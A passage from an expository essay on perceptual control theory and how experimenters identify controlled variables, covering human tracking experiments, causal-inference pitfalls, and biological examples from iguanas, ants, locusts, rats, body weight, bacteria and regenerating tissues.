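|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 |
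| 10 | −9.1 | 0.9 |
| 50 | −9.8 | 0.2 |
| 200 | −9.95 | 0.05 |

We can now work out the small drop in the heated room. If we measure temperature as the difference from 20 degrees, the reference value is 0. Opening the window is a disturbance of −10, because the room with the uncontrolled heater fell to 10 degrees. With a loop gain of 50, the thermostat lets the room fall by 0.2 degrees, to 19.8, and runs the heater at about 1,980 watts.

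An experimenter can also use the formula to measure the loop gain, G, without knowing the reference value. Changing the disturbance by some amount changes p by 1/(1 + G) of that amount. If the knot moves a twentieth as far as it would if the other end were tied to a peg, the loop gain is 19.

At high gain the output is close to r − d and barely depends on G. The agent does whatever cancels the disturbance, and how much it must do depends on its surroundings. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, gives the example of a cyclist who brakes for a pedestrian. On a wet road the cyclist has to squeeze the brakes harder to slow down by the same amount. An experimenter who recorded only pedestrians and squeezes would conclude that the cyclist had become more responsive, though only the road had changed. Marken calls this the *behavioural illusion*. Powers thought it undermined the programme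 of behaviourism, which looked for laws connecting stimuli with responses. The argument is sound for agents that control well. It is weaker for poor controllers, because at a gain of 1, for instance, a change in the agent's own responsiveness changes its output a great deal.

### What people see when they watch

The rubber-band demonstration also shows how badly people guess goals by eye. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, filmed a version on a whiteboard in which both people held pens in their loops to trace their movements. While the demonstrator on the right pulled the knot about, the volunteer on the left kept it over a dot. Viewers watched the 32-second video and wrote down what they thought the volunteer's instructions were.

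In the first study, nobody got it right. Viewers thought that the volunteer was copying the demonstrator, doing the opposite, or drawing something, such as a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. (The paper gives the number of participants as 102 in one place and 104 in another. The first must be correct, because the counts by sex and by occupation both add up to 102, and the 96 people it describes as 94% of the sample are 94% of 102.)

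The second study was online, and the description of the video now mentioned the knot. Of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before, 26 (13%) gave the right answer. In the third study, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot closely and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the first group and four of the second gave the right answer. Willett and colleagues conclude that directing people's attention to the knot doesn't help. But when asked to rate from 0 to 10 how much of the time they had watched each, the people told to watch the knot gave the knot an average of only 4.8 and the pen 4.3. We don't know how they would have done if they had kept watching the knot.

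These viewers were watching a perturbation experiment in which the demonstrator disturbed the knot throughout. The evidence was on the screen, but the controlled variable hardly moved, and people looked for a purpose in what was moving.

The volunteer's pen movements can also be accurately described as "doing the opposite of the demonstrator", as the algebra predicts. Willett and colleagues built a computer model that controlled only the distance between knot and dot, and received information about the demonstrator's pen only through the knot. Its pen movements correlated with the volunteer's at .98. This shows that mirroring can arise as a side effect of controlling that distance, but the volunteer could still have been mirroring on purpose, since a model that reversed the demonstrator's movements would presumably have fitted about as well. We know the volunteer's goal here because the researchers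 assigned it.

When the researchers set the model's reference value exactly on the dot, its typical error was 7% of the range of movement. When they let the reference value vary, the error fell to 3%, with the knot held slightly to one side of the dot. They hadn't expected this offset, but realised that the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle, so the knot looked centred to him when it wasn't. Like the thermostat under the lamp, he was controlling what he sensed.

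Powers demonstrated an even larger gap between movement and purpose in 1987. A person used a joystick to draw two squares and a triangle on a computer screen while their hand moved in a rough circle. The computer turned the hand's small departures from the circle into movements of the drawing dot. Somebody watching only the hand would have taken those departures for mistakes.

### Cause without correlation

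Statistical methods can miss a controlled variable too. In a tracking task that Powers reported in 1979, people moved a handle to keep a cursor on a fixed target while a computer added an invisible disturbance to the cursor. The cursor was the only thing on the screen they could use to judge how to move. Yet their hand movements had almost no correlation with the cursor's position and a correlation of about −.99 with the disturbance.

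Marken repeated the experiment the following year and ran it twice with the same disturbance. The hand movements were nearly identical on the two runs, but the cursor movements on one run were not correlated with those on the other. If a pattern in the cursor's movements had caused the hand's movements in the ordinary one-way sense, that pattern should have appeared on both runs.

Kennaway shows why this happens, using a simulated controller whose output changes at a rate of 100 times the error. The disturbance drifts at random over about a second, while the controller needs only about a hundredth of a second to correct an error. After 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

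| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

In these simulations, Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, every pair of variables with a direct causal link is uncorrelated, and the one pair without a direct link has a nearly perfect correlation.

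The 0.002 is a matter of calculus. With a reference value of 0, the controller's rule is

rate of change of o = −100p

so the controlled variable is proportional to the rate at which the output is changing. To correlate the output with its own rate of change, we multiply the two at each moment and add up the products. The total is half the difference between o² at the end of the run and o² at the start. The output stays within limits, so this difference stays small however long the run lasts, and the correlation shrinks towards zero. Collecting more data therefore makes the link harder to find. The −0.999 is simpler. The controlled variable hardly moves, so the output has to be almost exactly the negative of the disturbance.

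Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume that if one variable directly affects another, the two will be correlated. Kennaway calls this assumption *faithfulness*, its technical name, and shows that control systems violate it in a wide range of settings because their function is to prevent the correlation. Methods that rely on it will fail on any record of behaviour that contains a well-controlled variable. They would tend to link the disturbance directly to the agent's action and miss the variable the action controls.

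An experimenter also can't easily calculate the controlled variable from its causes, and so has to measure it directly. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the experimenter measures most of the disturbance but misses a tenth of its variance, then estimates the controlled variable by adding the output to the measured part. The estimate's correlation with the true value is only 0.13, because the missing part of the disturbance varies about seven times as much as the controlled variable does.

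Experiments can still succeed where passive observation fails. If an experimenter disturbs a variable by an obvious route and sees almost no effect, that is good evidence that the variable is controlled. Marken used this method in 1982 to work out people's intentions. In the version that *Linear Causation* describes, two people each did ten one-minute trials with two lines on a screen. Each person secretly chose one line and used the arrow keys to move it back and forth as they liked. The keys moved both lines, at different rates, and the computer added random disturbances. Runkel writes that nobody could tell from watching the screen which line a person had chosen.

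The correlations with the disturbance showed which line the person had chosen. For the chosen line, they averaged −.05 for one person and .09 for the other. For the unchosen line, they averaged .36 and .34. The chosen line had the lower correlation on all 20 trials, but on one trial the two figures were .25 and .28, which would be poor evidence without the other 19.

### Distance or angle

Marken later tested two possible controlled variables in a task where the goal seems obvious. A target moves up and down a screen unpredictably, and a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The person could be controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target, as most observers would assume, or controlling the angle of an imaginary line between them to keep it horizontal. In ordinary tracking, both goals require the same mouse movements.

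Marken tested whether people control the angle or the vertical distance between cursor and target by placing the cursor up to 980 pixels to one side of the target. This changes the angle that an error produces, but not the vertical distance. If the cursor is 10 pixels too high, the line between cursor and target tilts by nearly 6 degrees at a separation of 100 pixels, but by only 0.6 degrees at 980. Someone who controls the angle should therefore react less to the same error at wider separations. Their loop gain would be lower, so their tracking should get worse. Someone who controls the vertical distance should track equally well at every separation.

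Two people, one of whom had Marken's initials, each did ten one-minute trials, one with an easy target movement and one with a hard one at each of five separations from 0 to 980 pixels. The mouse moved the cursor only up and down, so the participants couldn't oppose the sideways shift, and the usual form of the test wouldn't work. Marken instead simulated a person of each kind and compared the simulations with the real people.

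Both people tracked worse as the separation grew. Marken used R squared, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely the simulated scores rose and fell with the human ones. The model that controlled the angle averaged .99, and the one that controlled the distance averaged .51. But R squared doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, and the angle model tracked much better than the people did at every separation.

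Marken then tried to save the distance hypothesis by supposing that people might control the distance but be unable to see small errors when the cursor is far from the target. He made the distance model ignore any error below a threshold, and chose a different threshold for each separation. With these four fitted thresholds, the model matched the human scores well. The angle model matched them equally well with only one fitted number, a fixed amount of random noise in its movements.

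An experimenter who can also adjust their assumptions about what an agent can perceive can therefore make a wrong guess about its goal fit the results. The angle model is simpler, but that isn't a very strong argument for it here, because people quite plausibly judge distances less well across a wide gap.

To decide between the models, Marken needed data he hadn't used to choose the thresholds, so he compared their cursor movements with people's from moment to moment. The distance model's cursor trailed the target by a steady amount, which grew with the separation. People's cursors wandered around the target, and more widely at larger separations. The angle model with noise produced the same pattern and fitted the human movements better than the distance model at every separation.

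This is strong evidence against the distance model with thresholds, but weaker evidence against control of distance in general, because none of the four models Marken compared controls distance with random errors that grow with the separation. Such a model might wander in the same way.

*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes a general rule that would catch many such repairs. It would require a model of someone's behaviour to reproduce what that person does under new disturbances, as well as fit the data used to build it. The rule can only eliminate models that somebody has thought of, but it makes a failed model much harder to patch.

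### Critics and replies

Some critics say that the test adds nothing to an ordinary experiment. They argue that you can show a thermostat controls the room's temperature just by putting a heater near it and watching the furnace output fall. Marken replies that a device controlling something else, such as humidity, might respond in the same way. The boiler that kept its radiator water at 50 degrees is an example, since its heat output rose when the window opened although it wasn't controlling the air temperature. Even so, Powers's test seems to be an ordinary experiment in which the candidate variable is one of the things measured. Marken thinks psychologists must choose between the two methods, as between a round earth and a flat one, but nothing in the logic of the test requires this.

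Another objection is that the demonstrations reveal little about human nature, because the experimenter tells people to keep a knot over a dot and they do so. Marken answers that every psychology experiment gives its participants a purpose, through instructions or, with animals, through hunger. The instructions are useful to anyone who wants to infer goals, because they can check the goal the method infers against the one the experimenter assigned. But the demonstrations don't show how well the method would work on a goal that nobody assigned.

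Some of the demonstrations involve something more complex than the position of a knot. In one that Powers reported in 1992, the screen showed the name of a US president, and a disturbance kept changing it to an earlier or later one. People moved a handle to bring the right name back, which they could do only if they remembered the order of the presidents.

In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, Powers (1993) blames part of the resistance on a diagram. An engineer's drawing of a control system has an arrow labelled "input" on the left and one labelled "output" on the right, which psychologists read as stimulus and response. To the engineer, the input is the setting a user dials in, and the output is the variable the customer wants controlled. In an organism, the setting comes from inside, where an experimenter can't reach it. Researchers who assumed that the whiteboard volunteer's reference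 value was the dot itself, because those were the instructions, would have been slightly wrong.

Wilson (2016), who belongs to the rival school of ecological psychology, makes a more searching criticism in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*. He agrees that behaviour is closed-loop control, but objects that the theory has no account of what information an organism's surroundings provide, so researchers can put almost any variable into a model and a good fit explains little. His example is a task in which people turn two flags by hand. People who turn the flags in opposite phase tend to slip into symmetrical movement as they speed up. Marken's model doesn't do this, as Marken had acknowledged, and Wilson takes the discrepancy as a sign that the model controls the wrong variables.

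Marken replied in the comments that the theory's equations severely constrain its models, and that the theory gives researchers a clear job, finding controlled variables. He also doubted that the slip mattered much, asking whether pianists who play two independent melodies keep lapsing into symmetry. This doesn't answer the objection, because the slip happened in the task that the model was supposed to explain. Wilson is also right that the theory offers little help in thinking of candidate variables. But his example suggests that the theory isn't just unconstrained curve-fitting, since a guess about the controlled variables led to a prediction that proved wrong.

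### When the test works

The test must start from a guess, and Runkel describes a game that shows how hard guessing can be. One player arranges four coins in a pattern and writes the pattern down. The other player moves coins to discover it. If a move breaks the pattern, the first player corrects it; otherwise, the first player says "No error". The guesser stops once sure they can make three moves that will be corrected and three that won't. Guessers often settle on a geometric pattern when the other player was keeping the coins in order of date or size, or alphabetically by name.

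Six correct predictions can still leave doubt about which pattern the other player wanted. In one of Runkel's examples, the guesser says the pattern was a Z, the other player says it was an N, and an onlooker thought it was a zigzag. Runkel treats this as a difference in wording, but a quarter turn of the whole layout would make the Z into an N. A player who wanted a particular letter would correct that, while one who only wanted a zigzag would not.

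The experimenter also has to know what would happen if the agent did nothing. For rubber bands and heated rooms, the experimenter can predict this from physics. In other cases, the experimenter can sometimes remove the agent and apply the same disturbance, as with the peg in the table.

The disturbance must also move the variable without moving the other candidates, as the lamp did with the thermostat's sensor. Pulling on the knot can't show whether the controller is keeping it at a place on the table or at a place relative to the dot. Runkel suggests moving the paper with the dot on it. If the controller moves the knot along with the paper, the controlled variable is the knot's position relative to the dot. Forcing a variable to a chosen value is less informative. Kennaway points out that the experimenter either overpowers the agent, which puts it in an abnormal state, or fails and has only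 added another disturbance.

The reference value should be fairly steady. Runkel warns that people may revise their standards at any time, and that the experimenter then has to start over. But the method can tolerate changes that are independent of the disturbance. In the experiment with the two lines, it still identified the line people had chosen, even though they moved it wherever they liked. Changes are a problem when the disturbance causes them, as when an agent gives up a goal or adopts a new one because it notices someone interfering.

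Two conflicting goals can also look like one goal. In another of Runkel's games, both people try to keep the knot over a dot, but their dots are a quarter of an inch apart. If neither gives way, the knot stays between the dots until a rubber band breaks. The algebra shows that if each person has a loop gain of 50, the knot will be about an eighth of an inch from each dot, and each person will be pulling hard enough to move it some six inches if unopposed. An experimenter who tested the knot's position would find it very well controlled, but with a reference value that neither person has. Runkel adds that the same kind of conflict can arise inside one person.

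The test doesn't identify everything an agent controls or could control. In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) asked 16 students to control either a shape, a motion or a sequence in the same animated display. A test on a student controlling the shape should reject the motion and the sequence, although the student could have controlled either on request.

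Goals also serve other goals. Willett and colleagues note that the volunteer pulled on the rubber band to keep the knot over the dot, and kept it there to follow instructions. Disturbing the knot can reveal only the goal of keeping it over the dot. To find out whether the volunteer was following instructions, an experimenter would have to change them, for instance by asking him to hold the knot somewhere else.

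## From the 1970s: What animals, tissues and bacteria defend against disturbance

In Powers's demonstrations, the experimenter told people what to control. Biologists can't instruct an iguana or a bacterium, so their experiments show how well the method works on goals that nobody assigned. Biologists have also had to deal with reference values that change, and with variables that return to their old values even though nothing may be controlling them.

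### Lizards with a fever

Desert iguanas control their body temperature by moving between warmer and cooler places. Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger (1974), in *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis*, used this behaviour to measure the animals' reference values, which biologists usually call *set points*. An iguana in a chamber with a warm side and a cool side moves back and forth, leaving the warm side at one body temperature and the cool side at a lower one. These two temperatures mark the range it keeps to.

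Iguanas get warmer when they are infected. In *Fever and antipyresis in the lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis*, researchers injected nine iguanas with dead bacteria in an artificial desert, with daytime temperatures from 30 to 55 degrees depending on where a lizard sat. Their body temperature rose by 2.7 degrees that day. The next day it averaged 41.6 degrees, 4.2 degrees higher than on a control day.

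The infection might have raised the reference value or damaged the iguanas' ability to control their temperature. A higher reference value should move both turning points up, whereas poor control should push them apart, because a sluggish iguana would stay too long on both sides. Vaughn and colleagues also describe how control fails in lizards with damage to the posterior hypothalamus, a brain region. Those lizards cannot maintain a high body temperature, but the infected iguanas did. The infected iguanas must also have kept avoiding the hottest spots, because a lizard that stayed at 55 degrees would have died.

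Fever seems to help infected animals survive. For *Fever and survival* (1975), researchers infected iguanas with live bacteria and kept them at fixed temperatures between 34 and 42 degrees. More of the warmer iguanas survived. Because the researchers set the temperature, this benefit of fever isn't evidence of what an iguana controls.

The experimenter can also move the reference value by accident. Cabanac and Gosselin (1993), in *Emotional fever in the lizard Callopistes maculatus*, found that handling alone makes lizards of another species seek heat. Injecting a lizard also involves handling it, so the fair comparison is with lizards given a harmless injection. A sick lizard also needs somewhere warm to go if it is to raise its temperature. In a uniformly cool room, its reference value could rise by 4 degrees without any visible effect on its temperature. *When cold-bloods heat up*, a meta-analysis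 of studies on amphibians and reptiles, found that this kind of fever is widespread but varies a great deal, perhaps partly with the warmth available.

### Ants on stilts

Saharan desert ants wander more than 100 metres in search of food and then walk straight back to the nest. In 2006 biologists at the universities of Ulm and Zurich tested whether the ants measure the distance by their strides. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and shortened others' by cutting them halfway along the shin. They then released the ants in a longer channel. Each ant walked steadily, then paced back and forth around the place where the nest should have been.

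The biologists put the altered ants back in the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder. This time, the ants had made the outward trip on their altered legs too. Each group had 25 ants.

| Legs | Where ants searched, legs altered at the feeder | Where they searched after walking out on the altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 metres (unaltered) | |
| Stilts | 15.30 metres | 10.55 metres |
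| Stumps | 5.75 metres | 10.25 metres |

In the second test, the ants found the right distance on the same altered legs, so they weren't simply clumsy or distressed. The results also rule out the possibility that the ants simply timed their walk. Ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ones (0.29 metres per second against 0.31), so in the usual time they would have covered only about 9.5 metres.

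The size of the overshoot is harder to explain. Stilts lengthened the ants' strides by 14%, which should have taken them to about 11.6 metres, but they went 50% too far. The biologists explained most of the difference by assuming that the ants on stilts had walked at 0.48 metres per second, but this is unconvincing because the ants' measured average was much slower. In a follow-up the next year, the biologists compared strides at equal stepping rates and reported that the predictions matched.

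So the ants track a proxy for distance. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* describes an odometer that counts steps and allows for stride length, which varies with speed and load. Ants even judge the distance correctly when hills on part of the route make them walk farther, according to *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector*. An experimenter who had tried only loads, speeds and hills could have concluded that ants track the true distance. Ants allow for changes they commonly meet, so experimenters needed an unnatural disturbance to expose the proxy.

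### Locusts with the wrong food

A locust needs both protein and carbohydrate. The biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer developed a way to study these needs together by offering animals different pairs of foods. In an invented example, protein makes up 80% of the nutrients in one food and 20% in the other, so a locust that eats equal amounts gets 50% protein. If the experimenter replaces the second food with one that has 40%, equal amounts give 60%. To stay at 50%, the locust has to eat three times as much of the new food as of the first.

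*Body mass and growth rates predict protein intake across animals* reports a test of this kind on the South American locust. Which pair of foods the locusts were offered made no significant difference to the mix they ate. This suggests that they control the mix, though a non-significant difference is weaker evidence than a precise measurement showing that the difference is small. But the mix changed greatly with age. Nymphs in their third stage ate 1.37 parts protein to 1 part carbohydrate, while adults ate 1 part protein to 2.66 parts carbohydrate. An experimenter who compared young locusts on one pair with adults on another would wrongly conclude that nothing controls the mix.

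If a locust has only one food, it can eat more or less of it but can't change the mix. Suppose it needs 10 milligrams of each nutrient, and the food has three parts protein to one part carbohydrate. A locust that eats x milligrams of carbohydrate also gets 3x of protein. One possible rule is to stop as close to the target as possible, which means making

(3x − 10)² + (x − 10)²

as small as it can be. The answer is x = 4, so the locust eats 12 milligrams of protein and 4 of carbohydrate. Another possible rule is to go on until the surplus of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other, which gives 15 and 5.

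*Nutrigonometry IV* tests the first rule with geometry. If we plot protein against carbohydrate, a single food is a straight line from the origin. At the point on that line nearest to the target, a line drawn to the target meets it at 90 degrees. For *Locusta*, a locust with a specialised diet, the measured angles stayed close to 90 degrees. *Schistocerca*, which eats a wide range of plants, accepted larger surpluses, and its angles were often below 90 degrees on the most unbalanced foods. (In the example, eating 15 and 5 gives 63 degrees.)

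In the heated room, a disturbance too large for the heater to correct hid the thermostat's goal. When an animal has two goals, a disturbance too large to correct can show how it weighs one against the other. An experiment in which locusts can reach their target for both nutrients would not show this, because they would eat the same meal however they weighed the two.

### Keeping a robber at a distance

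A rat with food swerves away when another rat tries to steal it. Researchers had thought that the rat calculates how wide to swerve, based on factors such as how long the food takes to eat and who the robber is. In *A cybernetic perspective on food protection in rats*, Bell and Pellis argued that this seemingly complex behaviour could come from a simple rule, in which the rat gains and then keeps a certain distance between the robber's nose and its own. If so, the controlled variable is a relation between two animals, and an observer who tracked only one couldn't find it.

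*Control in living systems* (Bell, 2013) describes the experiment in detail. Seven rats defended food in a clear cylinder 40 centimetres across while a camera filmed them from below through a mirror. Bell measured about 36 dodges per rat, all made away from the walls. Each rat faced a larger and a smaller robber, and ate either azuki beans or banana pellets, which are about the same size but take different times to eat.

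The angle through which the robber moved had a correlation of −.06 with the distance between the noses, but .45 with the angle of the dodge. The distance also varied less, with a standard deviation that averaged 31% of its mean, compared with 41% for the dodge angle.

This fits control of distance better than a fixed swerve, but the result is much less clear than in Powers's tracking task, where hand and disturbance correlated at about −.99. A spread of 31% is not tight control. For one of the seven rats, the robber's movement was related about as strongly to the distance (−.21) as to the dodge (.22). The robber's angle may be an incomplete measure of the disturbance because it leaves out speed. A more direct test would be to calculate from the same films how much the distance would have varied if each rat had made its average swerve every time.

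The type of food changed the distance at which rats began to dodge. On Bell's account, food alters the reference value, much as infection does in iguanas, and the rat doesn't need to calculate a swerve. Bell also removed the whiskers of some rats, and both the whiskers and the eyes of others, and concluded that the system is relatively robust to interference. This suggests that rats have several ways to sense how close a robber is. If so, finding no change after blocking one sense would not be evidence against the proposed variable.

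Crickets seem to use the same rule, although they hold food in their jaws and their lineage split from that of rats at least 500 million years ago. The simulated animals in *Evolving the tactics of play fighting* also reproduced the usual tactics without predicting their opponents' moves. So an animal can dodge well without predicting, though real rats may still predict.

### Does the body defend its weight?

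People usually return to their earlier weight after dieting, or after overeating for an experiment. *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) explains how this apparent control could arise without the body regulating its weight.

In the set-point theory, fat tissue produces a signal, mainly the hormone leptin. The brain compares the signal with a target and adjusts how much the person eats and how much energy the body uses. The settling-point theory involves no target. Speakman and colleagues compare body fat to the water in a lake. Rain raises the level, a higher level makes water flow out faster, and the level settles where outflow equals inflow. Similarly, a heavier body uses more energy, so weight settles where energy use matches the energy in the food eaten.

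Their example is a man who weighs 70 kilograms and both eats and uses 12 megajoules a day. If he eats only 9 megajoules a day, he loses weight and so uses less energy, until he uses only 9 and his weight stops falling. When he goes back to eating 12, he returns to 70 kilograms. His weight behaves like the temperature of the room with the uncontrolled heater, which drifts back to 20 degrees after a party, but an observer could easily think that his body had been defending 70 kilograms.

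The close match between the energy people eat and the energy they use doesn't settle the question either, because the flows into and out of a lake can match just as closely. An average western European man of 45 gains about half a kilogram a year, so he takes in only 0.27% more energy than he uses.

But we can compare the speed of the return with that of a passive system. Suppose that the man's energy use is proportional to his weight and that each kilogram he loses or gains holds 30 megajoules (both are simplifications). On 9 megajoules a day, he would settle at 52.5 kilograms. After going back to 12, he would gain 0.1 kilograms on the first day and take about four months to regain half of what he had lost. If he gains weight much faster, he is either eating more than before or using less energy than expected for his weight.

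Both seem to happen. In the Minnesota Experiment, published in 1950, volunteers on a very low-calorie diet lost about a quarter of their weight and then levelled off, as the settling-point theory predicts. When the restriction ended, they regained weight rapidly, which suggests that they were overeating. A later analysis linked the overeating to how much fat, and to a lesser extent lean tissue, they had lost. It found that their psychological response to the restriction, which is a confound, mattered just as much. There is also evidence that resting energy use falls by more than the weight loss explains.

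The set-point theory doesn't easily explain why obesity has become so much more common since the 1980s, or why people gain weight at college and after marrying. Its supporters can reply that the set point has moved, but Speakman and colleagues object that a point that depends on marital status can hardly be called fixed.

This objection isn't decisive, because an iguana's reference value moves too. *Fatness and fitness*, which models how evolution would shape fat storage, also predicts that animals' set points vary with conditions. Measurement is the bigger problem. An experimenter can find an iguana's reference value from its turning points, but a moved set point can't explain an animal's weight if that weight is the only evidence that the set point moved.

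Speakman and colleagues prefer a model with two limits. The body strongly resists falling below the lower limit or rising above the upper one, and in between weight mostly follows circumstances. They suggest that the risk of starvation shaped the lower limit and the risk of predators the upper one, which may have drifted upwards in some people once humans had little to fear from predators. These experiments could help to separate the theories:

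| Experiment | Settling point | Single set point | Two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise daily energy use for months, with free access to food | Intake stays the same and weight falls to a new level | Intake rises and weight holds | Weight falls until it nears the lower limit, then intake rises |
| Cause a small weight loss, then allow free eating | Intake returns to its old level | Intake exceeds its old level until the weight is back | Intake returns to its old level |
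| Cause a large weight loss, then allow free eating | Intake returns to its old level | Intake exceeds its old level until the weight is back | Intake exceeds its old level only until weight is above the lower limit |

These predictions assume that, in a system with a settling point, intake is the part that isn't controlled. The experiments would have to be long, because people's eating varies greatly from day to day and matches their energy use only over weeks or months.

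Researchers can also give the sensor a false reading, as the lamp did with the thermostat. People whose bodies can't make working leptin eat huge amounts and become very obese, much as a heater keeps running if its thermostat always reads cold. But daily leptin injections reduce weight by much less than they should if leptin were the main signal in a single set-point system. This fits a body that defends strongly against losing fat and more weakly against gaining it. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* found no consensus on which model is right. In *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, Speakman and Hall list seven, including one in which the apparent regulation is an illusion.

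### Bacteria that return to their old rhythm

*E. coli*, the bacteria in Lee and McShea's experiment, steer by changing how often they tumble into a new direction. If an experimenter adds an attractant evenly to the water, the bacteria tumble less at first, then return almost exactly to their old rate even though the attractant is still there.

In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Uri Alon and colleagues changed the amounts of proteins inside the cell to test whether this return depends on a delicate balance among them. The usual tumbling rate and the time the cells took to return to it both changed a great deal, but the return stayed just as precise. The cells therefore defend their tumbling rate against attractant, but not against changes in their own proteins.

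A simplified model shows how this can work. Let a be the activity of the cell's receptors, which makes it tumble. Attractant lowers a, and chemical tags on the receptors raise it again. One enzyme adds tags at a steady rate R, and another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate Ba. The number of tags then changes at the rate

R − Ba

and stops changing only when a = R/B. The amount of attractant doesn't appear in this result, so the activity always returns to the same level. Doubling R doubles that level, but the return is still exact. Engineers call this *integral feedback*, because the correction keeps building up for as long as any error remains. The loop in Powers's algebra always leaves a small error, and mathematicians have since proved what a perfect recovery implies about a system's inner workings.

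The return of the bacterium's tumbling rate to its earlier level keeps the cell sensitive to the next change in attractant, so it can keep climbing towards higher concentrations. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that the bacterium's main goal is to tumble at that rate. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* similarly treats adaptation in general as a means of maintaining biological function. An observer could find that an organism controls a variable almost perfectly and still learn little about the outcome this control serves.

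### Tadpole faces and two-headed worms

In 2012 the laboratory of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, reported interfering with a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes in frog embryos. Many of the tadpoles developed misshapen faces, but some of the defects disappeared before the tadpoles turned into frogs. According to *Bioelectric networks*, the facial organs took new routes, and moved different distances, to form a normal face. If each organ had moved a fixed distance along a fixed route, those that started in the wrong place would have stayed misplaced.

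Untreated tadpoles also develop more similar facial cartilage as they approach metamorphosis, so some of the improvement may be part of ordinary development, although ordinary development may itself include this kind of correction. Some defects persist. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* examines these, and notes that earlier work left unclear how a tadpole detects that something is out of place.

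Flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment, and experiments on them come closer to changing a reference value. Fallon Durant and colleagues in Levin's group cut up flatworms and treated the pieces with a drug that blocks electrical connections between cells. Mika reports in *Flatworms’ Synapses Steer Body Shape* that 72% of the pieces regrew normally, 25% grew two heads and 3% did not regenerate. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, the pieces grew into two-headed and normal worms in the same ratio as before. The normal-looking worms' tissues and the activity of their key genes had seemed ordinary, so the change showed only when those worms were cut again.

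*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes a similar treatment with a different outcome. The treatment made one species of flatworm grow heads shaped like those of other species, but the heads returned to their usual shape within a couple of weeks, according to Popular Science's *Scientists Have Made Worms With Heads Resembling Other Species*. The treatment seems to have changed the shape but not the reference value.

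The new reference value is less clear in the first experiment. If the normal-looking worms had stored "two heads" as their target, they should all have grown two heads when next cut. Only some did, so the treatment seems to have left them in a state that could lead to either one head or two. Reversing the electrical change could also restore normal regeneration, which is good evidence that the electrical state matters.

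### Do tissues have goals?

Levin argues that results like these justify talking about goals in tissues. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he describes the normal body shape as a set point that experience can rewrite without changing the underlying hardware. One of his examples is that a wound to a deer's antler can lead to an extra branch at the same place in later years, after the original antler has fallen off. He thinks experiments should decide whether a system has goals, with or without a brain.

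Some behavioural scientists reject talk of goals even for whole animals. *Self-organization of foraging behaviour from simplicity to complexity without goals* argues that animals choose food by simple rules operating at every level from cells upwards, and that high-level goals add nothing to the explanation. This objection is stronger for tissues, where biologists can hope to find the rules in chemical and electrical signals between cells.

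A thermostat follows a simple rule but still has a goal in the sense used here. Identifying a goal is useful if it helps to predict what happens after a new disturbance. For example, when researchers make newt kidney cells abnormally large, fewer of them join to form a tubule of the usual size. When the cells are huge, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube. Someone who knew the target size would predict this correctly, rather than expecting a much larger tubule based on the usual number of cells around it.

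Biologists need to know the mechanism as well as the target to predict which facial defects a tadpole will fail to correct, or to explain why a quarter of the flatworms grow two heads. Critics who hold, as Taylor did, that purpose requires desire and belief can accept all these results and still deny that tissues have purposes. A perturbation experiment can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the tubule to end up the same size.

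## From the 1980s: Whether an action depends on its outcome, and what an animal will pay for it

Taylor held that people act purposefully when they want something and believe that what they are doing will get it. A rat can't report its wants and beliefs, but an experimenter can make the food less attractive, or arrange that its arrival no longer depends on what the rat does, and see whether the rat carries on.

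### Spoiling the food away from the lever

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be pressing to get the food. Or each pellet may have strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, in which case the rat would press whenever it saw the lever, even if it no longer wanted pellets. As long as the rat likes pellets, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

A procedure called *outcome devaluation* can separate them:

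1. The rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive. One way is to let the rat eat its fill. Another is to give it the food and then an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything.

If a rat presses the lever to get the food, it should now press less than a rat that still likes the food, but if it presses because the lever is there, it should press just as much.

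The test runs without food because a rat that received the pellets could learn during the test that pressing now leads to food it dislikes. Without pellets, the difference between the two rats must come from what they already know about the food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* illustrates the problem. Rats that had been exposed to amphetamine kept pressing the lever after the experimenters had spoiled the food, though they visited the food tray less, so they evidently disliked the food. When the lever began to deliver the food again, the rats that had received no further drug pressed less. An experimenter who ran only this last test might have concluded that they had been pressing for the food all along.

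Illness might also make a rat less willing to press in general. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving hungry rats two foods, one that they earned by pressing and one that came free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other group an aversion to the free food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group, and follow-up tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

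Letting an animal eat its fill has a similar problem, because a full animal may do less of everything. The rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* therefore had two levers that earned different foods. After filling up on one food, they pressed that food's lever less than the other one.

### Food that comes anyway

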